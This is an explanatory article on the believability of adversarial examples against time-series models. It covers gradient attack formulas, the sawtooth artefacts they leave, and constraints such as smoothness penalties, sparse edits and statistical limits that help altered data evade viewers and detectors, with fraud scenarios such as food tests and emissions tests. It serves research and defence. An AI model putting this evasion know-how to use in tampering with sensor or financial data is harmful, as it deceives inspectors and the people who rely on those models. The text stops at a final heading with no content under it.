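# Believability of adversarial examples in time series

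## What it means for an altered time series to be believable

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, the readings of a temperature sensor, or the daily closing price of a share. A univariate series has one measurement per time step, and a multivariate series has several, for example from the channels of a motion sensor. The machine-learning models used on such data are mainly classifiers and forecasters. A classifier assigns the whole series to one of several classes, such as a normal or an irregular heartbeat. A forecaster predicts the next values from recent ones.

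An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output, or a particular output that the attacker wants. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) gives an example involving coffee beans. A neural network correctly classified a sample as Robusta from its spectrograph, which has the form of a series. After small changes to the curve, the network classified it as Arabica, the more valuable bean. A dishonest seller could in principle get past a food test this way.

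The network in that example is the victim model, the one the attack is meant to mislead. The fraud may also have to get past a food inspector who looks at the curve, or a program that screens the data for tampering. An altered series is believable to a given judge, human or machine, if that judge accepts it as genuine.

### How attackers compute the alteration

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ for the original series, $x'$ for the altered one and $f$ for the victim model. The perturbation is the difference $\delta = x' - x$. Most papers call $x'$ adversarial if

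$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, it is the largest change at any single time step, so the budget $\varepsilon$ is the most that any one value may move. With $p = 2$, it is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered series. Authors choose whether to set a size limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake.

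Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every time step at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which moving each value raises the loss. FGSM uses only that direction and moves every value with a nonzero gradient up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$.

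A linear model shows why such small changes are enough. If it has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.01$, a series of 1,000 steps gives a shift of 1, and a series of 24 steps gives 0.024. So longer series should be easier to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did find short series harder to attack. Of their 85 data sets, the one with the shortest series, at 24 steps, was the second hardest for both attacks they tried.

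The other attack they tried was the basic iterative method (BIM), which many papers call iterative FGSM or iFGSM. It comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, and it repeats FGSM in small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{ x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big) \Big\}.$$

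Clipping keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The attack computes a new gradient at each step, so it can correct its direction. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ can differ between papers. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) uses $\varepsilon$ for the size of one step, and the iFGSM formula in its main text has no clipping. Under that formula, a value could be $10\varepsilon$ from the original after ten steps.

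Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}), y)\big) \Big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves a series that has left the allowed region back to its nearest point. If $S$ holds every perturbation within $\varepsilon$ at each time step, this projection is just BIM's clipping. In their experiments Mądry and colleagues also restarted the search from many random points inside the region, and most authors mean this random start when they distinguish PGD from BIM.

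The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x + \delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa \Big).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the score the model gives class $i$ before it converts scores to probabilities. The term $g$ falls as the score for class $t$ rises above the highest score among the other classes, and $\kappa$ sets the margin the attacker wants. The constant $c$ balances the size of the change against the attack's success. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest $c$ at which the attack still succeeds.

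An attack on a forecaster can use the same methods, with the forecast error as the loss. Kurakin and colleagues point out that none of the gradient methods they describe is guaranteed to cause a misclassification. Papers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that change the victim model's output as intended.

All four formulas need gradients or raw scores from inside the victim model, so they require white-box access. A black-box attacker cannot see the internals but can send in inputs and watch the outputs. SimBA, a black-box attack that Sokerin and colleagues tested, adds random vectors from a fixed set, using only the model's output to guide it. A black-box attacker can also attack a substitute model and hope that the result fools the real one, which it often does.

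### Five properties that are easy to confuse

The bound $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$ measures the size of a change, but authors often use it as a stand-in for other properties, such as visibility. For instance, in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) set out to hide perturbations from human vision, and the figure they report in their abstract is a perturbation about 17.4% smaller than before. Smaller perturbations may well be harder to see, but showing this requires evidence about viewers.

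It helps to distinguish five properties. A perturbation is small if it stays within the budget, which anyone can check by subtracting the original series from the altered one. It is imperceptible if a judge who also has the original cannot tell the two series apart. The altered series is realistic if, seen without the original, it could have come from the real source. It preserves the label if its correct label is the same as the original's. It passes a detector if a program that sorts inputs into genuine and altered, which many papers call a discriminator, classifies it as genuine.

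An invented example shows how these come apart. The thermometer in a cold store writes down a reading every ten minutes, to a tenth of a degree Celsius:

3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5, 4.5

The correct label is "cold" if the last reading is 4.5 degrees or lower, and "warm" otherwise. The attacker's budget is 0.3 degrees. A simple detector accepts a record if every reading is between 2.5 and 8 degrees and has one decimal place. Suppose each altered version below changes the victim model's answer from "cold" to "warm", and the human judge looks at a plot.

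| Version | Readings | Small | Imperceptible | Realistic | Label kept | Passes detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | 3.3, 2.9, 3.8, 3.6, 4.5, 4.1, 4.8, 4.2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Colder day | 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.5 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Last reading | 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hundredths | 2.96, 3.16, 3.46, 3.86, 4.16, 4.36, 4.46, 4.46 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

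The zigzag is a small example of the sawtooth pattern, the rapid up-and-down jumps that many gradient attacks leave in a series. It stays within the budget at every step, but a large insulated room does not cool by 0.4 degrees and then warm by 0.9 within twenty minutes. The detector misses the zigzag because it wasn't designed to check for jumps.

The colder day is an ordinary record of a different day. Its changes are more than three times the perturbation budget. The detector rejects it for a poor reason, since it would also reject a genuine record from a colder day. In the hundredths version, the changes are too small to see on a plot, but this thermometer does not record a second decimal place, so a program that reads the digits detects them immediately.

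The version that changes the last reading is a problem for the usual definition. It meets both conditions, since the change is small and the model's answer has changed, but the new answer is correct. A series that ends at 4.6 is "warm" by the rule, so the attacker changed the correct answer along with the model's.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this gap with human labellers and images of handwritten digits. They define the correct label through an oracle $O$, in practice a group of people, and note that the norm-bounded definition merely assumes $O(x') = O(x)$. To test this assumption, they altered digits within a budget of 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and counted a success when at least roughly 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. Their automatic method succeeded on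 37% of the images, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88%. One model was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change within that budget. Its answers matched people's on only 12% of the handmade images, because it still gave the old digit after the digit had changed. The budget is large and the data are images of digits, so these percentages do not carry over to time series.

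Their argument about distances does carry over. If some distance always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as the classification task itself, and there is no reason to expect a simple norm to work.

The evidence on labels is less direct for time series. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) reports adversarial examples that were farther from the original, in Euclidean distance, than series of two different classes were from each other. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) reports the same when distance is measured by the largest single change,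 and calls an adversarial example valid only if it still belongs to the true class. Judgments from people who know the data would be stronger evidence that labels had changed than these distances are, but the findings show that a budget that sounds small can be large for the data in question.

How easily people can see a change of a given size also depends on the kind of data. In a toy example, *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) changed a single pixel of a photograph and a single time step of a heartbeat recording by the same 37.72%. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the altered time step shows up as an obvious spike.

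### The judge, and what the judge can compare

In the table, "realistic" meant realistic to a person looking at a plot. The same person would not find the hundredths version realistic if they saw the raw numbers. Believability always depends on the judge as well as the series, and much depends on what other information the judge has.

A judge with the original can look for any difference at all, but whether they notice one depends partly on how the two series are displayed. Delaying the cold-store record by one reading gives 3.0, 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5, which changes some values by as much as 0.4 and exceeds the budget. The two curves are easy to mistake for one another side by side but visibly different when overlaid. Gilmer and colleagues accordingly treat being indistinguishable as a matter of probability. They also ask whether a defender would have the original. If a man puts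 on a mask before he reaches the camera, the defender can compare the masked face with his bare face only if they saw it earlier. Similarly, when an attacker alters sensor readings before anyone stores them, there is no original to consult. Gilmer and colleagues have a separate category for that situation, the non-suspicious input, which only has to look like a real input to a human.

More often the judge has other series from the same source: last week's records, other patients' heartbeats, or, for a share, years of public prices. Wang and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a number, the camouflage coefficient. For a series $x'$ that belongs to class $i$ and that the model wrongly puts in class $j$, it is

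$$C(x') = \frac{\|x' - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x' - m_j\| / d_j},$$

where $m_i$ is the average series of class $i$ and $d_i$ is the typical distance of that class's members from the average. A value below 1 means that $x'$ lies relatively closer to its own class, and Wang and colleagues regard an attack with a value above 1 as a partial failure, since the model's answer is then no surprise. This makes the coefficient a check on label preservation as much as on realism. It can also miss roughness entirely: a small zigzag barely changes the distance to either average.

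In forecasting, an altered series can also be checked against itself. A forecasting model takes its input from a sliding window, so the value for ten o'clock appears in many overlapping inputs. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attacks treat each window separately and may raise that value in one window and lower it in the next. Each window could look believable alone, but no single record could have produced both, so an attacker who tampers with the real data stream cannot carry out the attack.

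A judge who has neither the original nor any related series can rely only on general knowledge of what such a source produces. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which is mainly about malicious software, formally distinguishes tests for preserved meaning, which use both the original and the altered object, from tests for plausibility, which use only the altered one. The plausibility tests are usually manual, because it is hard to write a program that detects what an expert would find odd.

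A detector falls between these cases because it normally receives one series at a time, without the original, but has been trained on many genuine and altered examples. It can therefore detect traces that no person would look for, but it can also miss an attack unlike any in its training data. Sokerin and colleagues found that formally small attacks on time series are easy to spot both by eye and with a simple detector, though people and the detector may be responding to different features.

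## Why early attacks ignored believability

Researchers took the first attacks on time-series models almost unchanged from image recognition. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 98% of the papers on attacking deep learning classifiers dealt with images or text. The algorithms, software and scoring methods available to anyone attacking a heartbeat classifier in 2019 therefore came from work on images. Researchers adopted these tools along with the habit of assuming that a small change is invisible.

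### What the early studies measured

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues adapted FGSM and BIM from CleverHans, a software library of attacks on image models. They set the budget to 0.1 "heuristically", following the image papers. Their main target was a ResNet, a deep network that slides short filters along the series. They attacked it on 85 data sets from the UCR archive, the field's standard public benchmark of labelled series. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. The altered series also reduced the accuracy of a second network, which the attack had not used, by 38.2% (FGSM) and 42.8% (BIM).

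In the paper, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues call the added noise imperceptible and show a few altered curves next to the originals, but they report no test in which a person or a program tried to tell them apart. They also map where the altered series lie relative to the genuine ones, but they computed those maps from the ResNet's internal representation. The maps therefore show how the victim model arranges the series and give little indication of how a curve looks to a person or another program.

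This gap matters because most of the proposed uses were frauds. Besides the coffee beans, they included hiding where a ham came from, getting a car through an emissions test, and disguising which appliances a household runs. A food inspector who notices a ragged spectrograph can measure the sample again. A fall in accuracy shows that the classifier is fragile, which is worth knowing, but a fraud also requires that nobody notices the altered data.

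Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, moved the same two attacks from classifiers to forecasters. One task was to predict a household's electricity use from seven variables, including voltage and current, recorded over almost four years. The other was to predict the next day's opening price of Google stock from the previous 60 days of prices and trading volume. They attacked a convolutional network (CNN) and two types of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU, which read a series one step at a time. Their score was the increase in root mean squared error, a standard measure of how far forecasts miss, at a budget of 0.2 on normalised data:

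| Victim model | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Google, FGSM | Google, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9% | 25.9% | 16% | 35.2% |
| LSTM | 12.3% | 22.9% | 12.9% | 27.2% |
| GRU | 11% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 28.9% |

In Mode and Hoque's plots, the BIM series lies close to the original, and they conclude that BIM is stealthy and likely to get past detection methods. However, they didn't test this with a detector or human viewers. Their budget of 0.2 also may not have been small. They don't state how they normalised the data, but the stock forecasts they quote all lie between 0 and 1. If the data were scaled to that range, each value could move by up to a fifth of it.

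In the household data, voltage, current and power are physically related, so an attack that changes each of them separately will usually produce inconsistent readings. A program could detect this with simple arithmetic, even though no plot of a single variable would show it.

Gallagher and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that classified Google's daily share price, using data from 2006 to 2018. The network took a 30-day window of day-to-day price differences and gave a "buy" or "sell" signal based on where the price would be 14 days later. They tried FGSM and a "Single Value" attack, which looks for the one entry that does the most damage when changed. They also tried a "Label Flip" attack, which corrupts the training labels but not the prices, so there is no altered series that could look wrong. They measured the classifier's accuracy and ran a trading simulation to estimate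 the financial damage. In their abstract, they describe the inputs that mislead AI systems as modified in ways people would not perceive, as image researchers had done.

Early researchers had a reasonable case for ignoring believability. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) attacked programs that look for faults in satellites and servers. They wanted to expose the weakness of these programs, and considered it futile to design a more complex attack if a simple one already did so. If a change of a tenth of a standard deviation ruins a fault detector, its owner should worry whether or not the altered data looks odd. But that result does not by itself show what an attacker could get away with.

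### Why a small change shows in a line chart

Slightly changing one number in a digital photograph makes one pixel a little lighter or darker but leaves the edges and shapes where they were. In a line chart, each number sets the height of the line at one moment, so changing it moves the line itself, and the neighbouring points show where it should have been.

This helps to explain the toy example from Wang and colleagues, in which the same 37.72% change was hard to find in a photograph and obvious in a heartbeat recording. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the recording has far fewer values. A photograph at the usual input size for that kind of image classifier has about 50,000 pixels, while a series in ECG200, the UCR data set they used, has 96 steps, so one step makes up a much larger share of what the viewer sees. Some of the difference therefore comes from the number of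 values and some from the way a chart displays them, and the example cannot separate the two. It also isn't direct evidence about FGSM, which makes small changes everywhere instead of one large change.

A budget is less meaningful for time series than for images. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 255, so a given budget is the same share of that range in every image. Tariq and colleagues point out that time series have no such range. They rescaled their data to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and used this to justify a budget of 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. Mode and Hoque's budget of 0.2 is on some other scale, so the two numbers cannot be compared without knowing how each team prepared its data.

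Image researchers could also rely on human judgment. If somebody slightly alters a photograph of a cat, almost anyone can confirm that it still shows a cat. Few time series can be checked this way. In FordA, one of the UCR data sets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked, each example consists of 500 measurements of engine noise, and the label records whether a part of the car has a particular fault. Most people could not tell the label from the original curve, so they cannot reliably judge whether it still fits after an attack. A mechanic or a signal engineer might do better, but finding a suitable expert for each of 85 data sets would take as much work as a separate research project.

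Human readability may affect how easily a data set can be attacked. In the same study, three of the archive's six simulated data sets were among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that the designers of these data sets chose patterns that make sense to people, so changes too small to notice may not alter the classifier's decision. Testing this would require asking viewers which patterns they recognise and which changes they notice.

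### How the sign step produces a sawtooth

The most recognisable trace of these attacks follows directly from the FGSM formula. Let $s_t$ be the sign of the gradient at time step $t$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ (leaving aside the rare case of an exactly zero gradient). FGSM replaces $x_t$ with $x_t + \varepsilon s_t$, so the difference between two neighbouring values becomes

$$x'_{t+1} - x'_t = (x_{t+1} - x_t) + \varepsilon\,(s_{t+1} - s_t).$$

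If the two signs agree, the last term is zero and the curve keeps its local shape. If they disagree, the attack adds or subtracts $2\varepsilon$ to the change between the two readings. In the cold-store zigzag, with a budget of 0.3 and alternating signs, a real rise of 0.2 degrees between the first two readings became a fall of 0.4.

The attack treats each time step as a separate input, so nothing in the formula favours matching signs at neighbouring steps. A convolutional network's filters typically mix positive and negative weights, so the harmful direction can change from one step to the next. If the signs were as random as coin tosses, half of all neighbouring pairs would have opposite signs and get the extra jump. If the signs match over a long stretch, the attack only shifts that stretch up or down, with a jump at each end. A single opposite sign in the middle of the stretch produces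 a spike.

A norm budget does not distinguish between perturbations that look very different. Suppose one perturbation adds $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and another alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. Both have a largest single change of $\varepsilon$ and a Euclidean size of $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, but the first moves the whole curve up without changing its shape, while the second makes it jagged. An attacker could shuffle any perturbation in time without changing either norm, because neither depends on order, which is most of what a viewer looks at in a time series.

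How visible the teeth are depends on how much the genuine series moves from step to step. A smooth wave with a standard deviation of 1 that repeats every 100 steps rises by about 0.09 per step at its steepest. With a budget of 0.1, a flip in sign adds or subtracts 0.2, which is enough to turn that rise into a fall. A daily share price already jumps up and down, so the same pattern could be much harder to pick out. Gallagher and colleagues, whose network took daily price differences as its input, note that financial series contain more noise than the data Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used. If an attacker alters the prices themselves, any extra $2\varepsilon$ goes directly into that input.

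BIM makes many small moves, and the roughness of the result depends on its settings. Mode and Hoque used 200 steps of 0.001, which add up to the whole budget of 0.2. A value therefore moved the full 0.2 only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step, and otherwise it ended up nearer the original. FGSM with the same budget moves every value by the full 0.2. This difference probably explains much of why the BIM curves looked closer to the originals in Mode and Hoque's plots, and a different step size or number of steps could have changed how close they looked.

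With larger or more numerous steps, clipping brings the sawtooth back. A value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of the budget, where clipping holds it. Its neighbour may move the other way to the opposite edge, in which case the two again differ by an extra $2\varepsilon$. Tariq and colleagues ran PGD with a step of 0.1, equal to their budget. With those settings, once a value reaches the edge, every later step leaves it at $-0.1$, $0$ or $+0.1$ from the original, so a smooth perturbation becomes very unlikely.

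In *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks*, Pialla and colleagues (2022) describe the "sawtooth and spikes" left by attacks adapted from image classifiers. They say such patterns are easy to see in time series, though they are invisible in images.

### Was believability really neglected?

Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, writes that introductory studies of attacks on time series "do not consider the believability of an adversarial example". The citations support this criticism poorly. Both are to papers from 2025, and in the next paragraph Luszczynski credits one of them, by Shen and Li, with an attack that uses a similarity measure to preserve the character of the original series. The criticism makes more sense as a comment on the older work described just before it, a 2020 study by Rathore and colleagues and the attack by Gallagher and colleagues. Luszczynski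 also describes the network in Gallagher and colleagues' attack as a forecaster of Google's share price, but it was a buy-or-sell classifier.

Early researchers largely left believability out of their tests and assumed their attacks already had it. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues and Mode and Hoque scored their attacks by the damage to the model and made no independent check of how the altered data looked. They did consider believability to some extent, since both groups called their perturbations imperceptible, and Mode and Hoque ranked BIM above FGSM partly because it seems stealthier.

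Tariq and colleagues went furthest in this direction. In an appendix, they overlay original and attacked satellite data, note that the curves coincide, and conclude that the changes "will go unnoticed by a human observer". The appendix reports no test with observers. An overlaid plot is some evidence, since it would show a large distortion, but the visibility of smaller changes depends heavily on scale. Suppose a chart is 50 millimetres tall and covers ten standard deviations, to leave room for occasional extremes. A change of 0.1 standard deviations then moves the curve by half a millimetre, about the thickness of a drawn line. Engineers investigating a suspected fault are likely to zoom in. If they zoom in on a quiet stretch that covers two standard deviations, the same change moves the curve by 2.5 millimetres, and the curve jumps by 5 millimetres wherever the change flips sign.

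There were exceptions, some of them early. In 2020 Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked forecasts of share prices and measured each change relative to the price. Belkhouja and Doppa limited how far an attack could alter a series' statistical features. Wang and colleagues found one earlier measure of imperceptibility made specifically for time series, which counts the time steps an attack changes, and judged it insufficient. Their heartbeat example shows why, since it changes only one step and is still obvious.

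Researchers never neglected believability completely. In 2022, Tariq and colleagues were still inferring from plots that perturbations were invisible, while Pialla and colleagues proposed an attack with smoother perturbations. Ismail Fawaz and Forestier, two of the researchers who had brought the image attacks to the UCR archive in 2019, co-wrote the later journal version of the smooth-attack study.

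## Constraints that make a perturbation harder to notice

FGSM and BIM leave a sawtooth pattern because their formulas don't link the change at one time step to the change at the next. An attacker can add this link as a penalty in the objective, or replace the budget with a limit on something other than the size of each change. Researchers have tried constraints on roughness, overall similarity, the number of altered steps, summary statistics and distortions of time. Each removes some traces of the attack but can leave others.

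### Penalising roughness

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, the journal version of the 2022 smooth-attack study, build their attack in two stages. The first, the Gradient Method (GM), looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$-\mu\, D_{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha \|\delta\|_2 .$$

Here $f$ gives the model's probability for each class, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the attack has moved those probabilities. The minus sign rewards a large move, and the second term keeps the perturbation small. The Smooth Gradient Method (SGM) adds a third term:

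$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} |\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| .$$

A fused-lasso penalty grows whenever the perturbation changes from one time step to the next. An alternating $\pm\varepsilon$ adds $2\varepsilon$ to the penalty at each change, while a constant shift adds nothing.

To compare results, Pialla and colleagues needed a measure of roughness. They adapted one from the software that draws smooth curves:

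$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t} (x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2 .$$

The term in brackets is the second difference, which is the change in slope at step $t$. A straight line therefore scores zero, however steep it is.

A perturbation that alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ has second differences of size $4\varepsilon$, so its roughness (the mean squared second difference) is $16\varepsilon^2$. A sine wave with a period of 20 steps and the same Euclidean size is about 1,700 times less rough. Each of its second differences is $2 - 2\cos(18°)$, or about 0.098, times the size of the value at that step. Its mean squared value is $\varepsilon^2$, so its roughness is about $0.0096\varepsilon^2$. However, its peaks reach about $1.4\varepsilon$, so it exceeds a per-step limit of $\varepsilon$, which the alternating perturbation satisfies.

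The penalty and the measure do not always agree. Each perturbation below covers 100 steps and has the same Euclidean size, $10\varepsilon$:

| Perturbation | Largest change | Fused-lasso sum | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating $\pm\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $198\varepsilon$ | $16\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sine wave, period 20 | $1.4\varepsilon$ | $28\varepsilon$ | $0.0096\varepsilon^2$ |
| Single spike | $10\varepsilon$ | $20\varepsilon$ | $6\varepsilon^2$ |
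| One step from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon$ | $0.08\varepsilon^2$ |
| Constant shift | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 |

The fused-lasso term penalizes a sawtooth heavily, but it penalizes a tall spike less than a gentle wave, and a sudden jump the same as a slow climb of equal height. SGM also has no cap on the change at a single step. The formula therefore does not rule out spikes, although Pialla and colleagues write that SGM cannot, by design, produce spikes or sawtooth patterns. A penalty on squared second differences would match their roughness measure more closely.

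Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a deep convolutional classifier, on all 128 data sets in the 2018 version of the UCR archive, and ranked the attacks by roughness on each. On average, SGM ranked smoothest and BIM roughest. In a plot of one series from the Beef data set, the only perturbation they could not see was SGM's, although it had the largest Euclidean norm of those shown. This is a single example that they judged themselves, but it is a clear case of a larger perturbation being harder to see.

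The smoothness term makes the attack somewhat less successful. GM, the same attack without that term, succeeded more often than SGM on almost every data set. When Pialla and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on two of the data sets, fewer attacks succeeded. They infer that spikes and sawtooth patterns help to mislead the network. SGM still changed the model's answer about as often as BIM overall, and with a smaller perturbation on most data sets.

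They also report that SGM has particular trouble with smooth series and with clearly distinct classes. Attackers need the smoothness term most on smooth series, because a sawtooth is most visible there. For example, a sine wave with a standard deviation of 1 and a period of 100 steps has a roughness of about 0.000016. An alternating perturbation of 0.1 adds 0.16, which makes the curve about 10,000 times rougher. Independent random noise with the same standard deviation has a roughness of 6, so the same perturbation adds less than 3%.

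SGM's altered series are also easy to defend against, at least when the defender expects them. Pialla and colleagues retrained the network on a training set that included these series. The attack's success rate then fell on 122 of the 128 data sets, and on 72 of them it fell to zero. They attribute this to the altered series being so close to the originals that a slightly more robust model can handle both. Because they trained and tested with the same attack, the result provides little evidence of how the retrained model would handle a different one.

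### Similarity to the original

Another approach is to compare the altered series with the original as a whole. Shen and Li (2025), in *Temporal characteristics-based adversarial attacks on time series forecasting*, use a similarity measure to preserve the character of the series they alter. How much a rule of this kind achieves depends on the measure and on the form of the data. Cosine similarity, a common choice, treats each series as an arrow in $T$-dimensional space and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

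$$\cos(x, x') = \frac{\sum_t x_t x'_t}{\|x\|_2 \, \|x'\|_2} .$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the original and perturbed series, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Requiring a high cosine similarity is a very weak constraint on price levels. If a share stays at 100 and the attacker makes it alternate between 102 and 98, the cosine is $100/\sqrt{10{,}004}$, or about 0.9998, although the share now falls or rises by about 4% every day. Even a threshold of 0.99 would allow the price to alternate between 86 and 114.

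The cosine stays close to 1 because every price is about 100, so a change of 2 hardly turns the vector. The cosine also does not depend on the order of the changes. If the attacker adds 2 throughout the first half of the record and subtracts 2 throughout the second half, the cosine is again 0.9998, even though the change now produces one jump instead of the zigzag's daily jumps. Nor does the cosine depend on scale, so it is exactly 1 if the attacker doubles every price.

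The similarity rule works much better when applied to day-to-day changes. Suppose the original's daily changes have a typical size of 1 and a sawtooth attack adds changes of 4 in alternating directions. If the added changes are unrelated to the original ones, the cosine between the original's changes and the attacked series' changes drops to about 0.24. A similarity rule can therefore exclude a sawtooth, but only if the attacker applies it to data in which the sawtooth is large, such as daily changes.

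### Changing only a few points

An attacker can also leave most of the series unchanged. The main example for forecasters is nVITA, a black-box attack that *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes and then imitates. nVITA changes $n$ values and specifies each change by its time step, variable and amount. It starts with random sets of changes, mutates and combines them, and keeps those that damage the forecast most. This search can take thousands of rounds, each of which queries the victim model.

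Xiao and colleagues reduce the computation needed by training a small convolutional network on nVITA's past results. For each time step, the network estimates how sensitive the forecast is to a change there and how large the change should be. The attacker then alters only the most sensitive steps. If a small network can learn which steps nVITA changes and by how much, a defender could probably learn this too.

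Xiao and colleagues contrast nVITA's few local changes with the sawtooth that FGSM leaves along the whole series. Changing one value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ adds only $6\varepsilon^2$ to the sum of squared second differences, a measure of roughness, against roughly $1{,}600\varepsilon^2$ for a zigzag over 100 steps. But a local change can still be sharp. To match the zigzag's Euclidean size, the single change has to be ten times as large, and it then has more than a third of the zigzag's roughness. Pialla and colleagues likewise point out that single-point attacks on classifiers need values so extreme that anyone would notice them.

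In *Robust multivariate time-series forecasting*, Liu, Park and colleagues (2023) attacked the forecast of one series indirectly, by altering past values in a small number of other series that the model also takes as input. Somebody who checks only the series being forecast finds it unchanged. Sparse changes can still be noticeable, although the paper's abstract puts "imperceptible" in brackets after "sparse", as if one followed from the other. Wang and colleagues changed a single step in a heartbeat recording, and the change was noticeable.

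Some researchers limit the number of altered steps for practical reasons. In *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, Liu and Jiang argue that an attacker often can't modify a whole series. Their attack on large language models used as forecasters caps the number of altered steps and searches for the best ones to alter.

In forecasting, "a few points" usually means a few points in each input window. The windows overlap, and the attack may pick different readings in each, so writing all those changes into one record could alter most of it. The attack in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* avoids conflicting changes to the same reading by using the same change at a given time in every window.

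### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa replace the budget with limits on features $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the series, such as its mean, its standard deviation and its kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. An altered series is acceptable if

$$|S_i(x') - S_i(x)| \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every } i .$$

For a series with several channels, the limit applies to the channel where the feature changes most. Their attack, TSA-STAT, computes the altered series as a polynomial of the original,

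$$x' = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots + a_d x^d ,$$

with separate coefficients at each time step. It adjusts the coefficients to lower the sum of two losses: one falls as the model moves towards the attacker's chosen class, and the other falls as the features return to their original values.

A polynomial transformation helps an attacker who wants to reuse one attack on many series, because its changes depend on the series, whereas a fixed perturbation adds the same numbers to each one. Belkhouja and Doppa claim that polynomials can reach altered series that an added perturbation cannot. This can't be literally true for a single series, because any altered series $x'$ equals the original $x$ plus the difference $x' - x$.

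Limits on the mean, standard deviation and kurtosis stop the attacker from moving the whole series up or making it much more variable. They don't preserve its shape, because all three features ignore the order of the values. An attacker could shuffle the cold-store readings 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5, 4.5 into any order without changing any of the three. How believable the result is depends on which features the attacker chooses to limit, and the definition allows ones that depend on order, such as the correlation between neighbouring values.

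### Warping and editing time

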